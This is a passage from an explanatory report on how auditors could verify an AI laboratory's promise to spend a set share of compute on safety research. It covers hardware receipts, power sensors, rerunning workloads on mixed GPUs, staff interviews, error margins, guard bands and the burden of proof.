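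Special hardware could count the operations directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which would issue a signed record, called a receipt, of how much computing went into each result. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key used to sign receipts.

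Receipts can be added together. Suppose three chips issue receipts for contributing 2, 3 and 5 × 10^21 operations to one model. A combined receipt could certify the total of 10^22 operations, and another could certify only that the total was below 2 × 10^22. The verifier would see only the last receipt, so it would not learn how much each chip contributed.

To count the operations behind a model, the receipts must track each intermediate result from chip to chip so that nobody counts the same work twice. A laboratory's annual total would be simpler to count, because each operation takes place on only one chip. In principle, the receipts could also show that at least 20% of a laboratory's operations were labeled "safety", without revealing the total, but the laboratory would still choose the labels.

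Estimates of when such hardware could be ready differ greatly. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. For hardware verification between governments, estimates from experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to need occasional physical inspections. They also still have to solve some counting problems, such as making sure that computing done elsewhere does not enter the system as ordinary data.

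### Problems with mixed hardware

A fleet with several types of chip is harder to verify than one with a single type. The verifier has to calibrate its instruments for each type, because the same power reading represents different amounts of work on an A100 and a GB200. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on one data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on consumer GPUs was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs. When they included training data from the GPU model they were testing, accuracy on new, undisguised runs reached 100%.

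Kimpson's method avoids transferring a classifier between chips, but it needs reference recordings from the operator's own hardware. With three chip types and ten kinds of permitted work, the verifier would need 30 sets of recordings and might have to repeat them when the software changed.

Different chips can also give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Chips round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

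*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that Nvidia's software orders calculations differently on different chip designs. The circuits that multiply matrices also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that Nvidia has not officially documented. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for exactly repeatable inference, therefore requires all chips to have the same design. To repeat all the work exactly, the verifier would need A100s for the safety researchers' work, H100s for the training run and GB200s for the rest.

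A verifier that cannot require an exact match has to accept results that are close enough. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical comparison will remain necessary where companies use several types of GPU and different software. The verifier then has to set a tolerance. If it is too tight, honest work will fail the test, and if it is too loose, some false work will pass.

A newer method may reduce the need for matching chips. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rounding rules of three Nvidia designs and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Their tests covered the designs used in the A100 and H100, but not the one used in the GB200. The method probably suits small samples best, because ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs at this arithmetic.

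Older chips may also lack the security features that verification needs. Baker and colleagues note that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so new features will take years to reach much of the world's compute. In the example fleet, the oldest chips do the safety research. If only the newer chips could produce receipts, the auditor would have strong evidence about every team's work except the safety team's, and that team's compute is what the laboratory had promised.

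### Readiness and trade secrets

| Method | Readiness | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from power or spending | in use | nothing beyond figures that are already available |
| Data-centre inspections | could start immediately | number, type and location of chips |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | mostly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | answers to agreed questions |
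| Power and current sensors | tested on single chips and in simulations | when chips are working and roughly what kind of work they do |
| Running samples again | tested on a small scale; needs trusted clusters | code, data and models, unless the cluster keeps them confidential |
| Hardware receipts | still a proposal | possibly just one total |

Staff are the best source of evidence about what chips are used for. A safety researcher knows roughly how many chips her team received, whether they worked and what she used them for. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the parts of a company's declaration that concern their own work and asking whether those parts are accurate. Regular private meetings with the verifier would make it harder for the company to identify or silence a whistleblower. An auditor would get the kind of evidence Kahn's sources gave about OpenAI's pledge, but with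 agreed questions and better protection for the employees. This method may miss a violation that only a few loyal employees know about.

Inspections, staff interviews and repeat runs of a few large workloads seem to be the best combination now available for checking a company's promise. Sensors could then help show whether the company's declarations leave out a large amount of work.

### Carrying an error margin into the share

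Whatever the method, the auditor will get a range instead of an exact share. Suppose the example laboratory gives its safety researchers 2,000 of its GB200s as well as all the A100s. The researchers now have 8,210 H100e and everyone else has 30,240, so the safety share is 21.4% if all the chips are equally busy. The auditor measures the compute each group uses, with a 95% margin of error of 8% on each measurement.

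If the two errors are independent, the margin for the share is approximately

*s* × (1 − *s*) × √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²),

where *s* is the share and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the margins for the two groups. This gives

0.214 × 0.786 × √(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The interval runs from 19.5% to 23.3%, so the auditor can't be confident that the laboratory reached 20%.

The result depends on how the errors are related. If a faulty meter overstates both groups' use by 8%, the share does not change. If one measurement is 8% too high and the other 8% too low, the true share could be anywhere from 18.8% to 24.2%. An auditor should use this wider range for any error the operator could influence, because those errors may not be random.

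Measuring for longer reduces only random errors. If the laboratory scored 21.4% in each of four years and the errors were independent, the margin of error for the average would be half that for a single year, and the interval would run from 20.4% to 22.3%. The auditor could then conclude that the laboratory had kept a four-year promise. But if the same calibration error affected all four years, the average would be no more accurate than a single result.

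### Guard bands and the burden of proof

Inspectors of manufactured parts face the same problem when a measurement is close to a legal limit. Under measurement standards, they can use a guard band, a gap between the legal limit and the limit they apply. If a part must weigh at least 100 grams and the scale is accurate to within 2 grams, the inspector may accept only parts that read 102 grams or more, which is a guard band of 2 grams.

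In the example, a guard band equal to the margin of error would raise the passing mark from 20% to about 22%, so the laboratory would need to give its safety researchers about 100 more GB200s. If better measurement reduced each group's margin from 8% to 2%, the passing mark would be about 20.5%, which the laboratory already exceeds. The guard band therefore gives the laboratory a reason to allow more accurate checks.

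A guard band can also protect the company. If the auditor had to prove a breach, it could declare one only when the measured share was below about 18.2%, because the whole interval would then be under 20%. Without a guard band, the verdict would depend only on whether the central estimate reached 20%, and both sides would share the risk of a wrong verdict.

| Measured safety share | Company must prove it kept the promise | Central estimate decides | Auditor must prove a breach |
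|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | broken | broken | broken |
| 19% | not proven | broken | no breach proven |
| 21.4% | not proven | kept | no breach proven |
| 23% | kept | kept | kept |

In measurement, uncertainty commonly counts against whoever makes the claim. A company that advertises a 20% share should therefore have to prove it, especially as it controls most of the evidence. A regulator that wants to fine the company should have to prove a breach. The same measurement could then be too weak to support either the company's claim or a fine.

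An agreement should say what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive checks could follow, then a temporary shutdown of some chips or a partial penalty. For a promised share close to 20%, the first two steps would usually be enough. The auditor could re-run more of the safety workloads or check the largest source of error first.

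### Proving a minimum and proving a cap

It is easier to prove that a company did something than that it did nothing else. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule requiring certain work needs evidence only that the work took place, while a rule that forbids or limits work also needs evidence about undeclared uses.

To verify a promised share, the auditor has to confirm that the safety work took place and that the total is no larger than the company says. Under a cap, unexplained work counts as restricted, so it is added to both the numerator and the total.

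Suppose a laboratory's chips could do 100 units of work in a year. The laboratory declares 80 units, including 17 of safety research and 15 of capabilities research, and the auditor confirms all 80. The sensors could still miss up to 5.9 undeclared units, the smallest limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for power readings.

| Commitment | Declared result | Worst case | Proven? |
|---|---|---|---|
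| At least 16 units for safety | 17 units | 17 units | yes |
| At least 20% of use for safety | 17 ÷ 80 = 21.3% | 17 ÷ 85.9 = 19.8% | no |
| At most 20% of use for capabilities research | 15 ÷ 80 = 18.8% | 20.9 ÷ 85.9 = 24.3% | no |

If the declared total stayed at 80 units, the laboratory could prove that it had kept the promised share by raising its safety research to 17.2 units, 1.2 more than the 16 it would need with perfect measurement. To prove that it had respected the cap, it would have to limit capabilities research to 11.3 units, 4.7 below the cap. The same gap in the evidence would therefore require a margin about four times as large for the cap as for the promised share.
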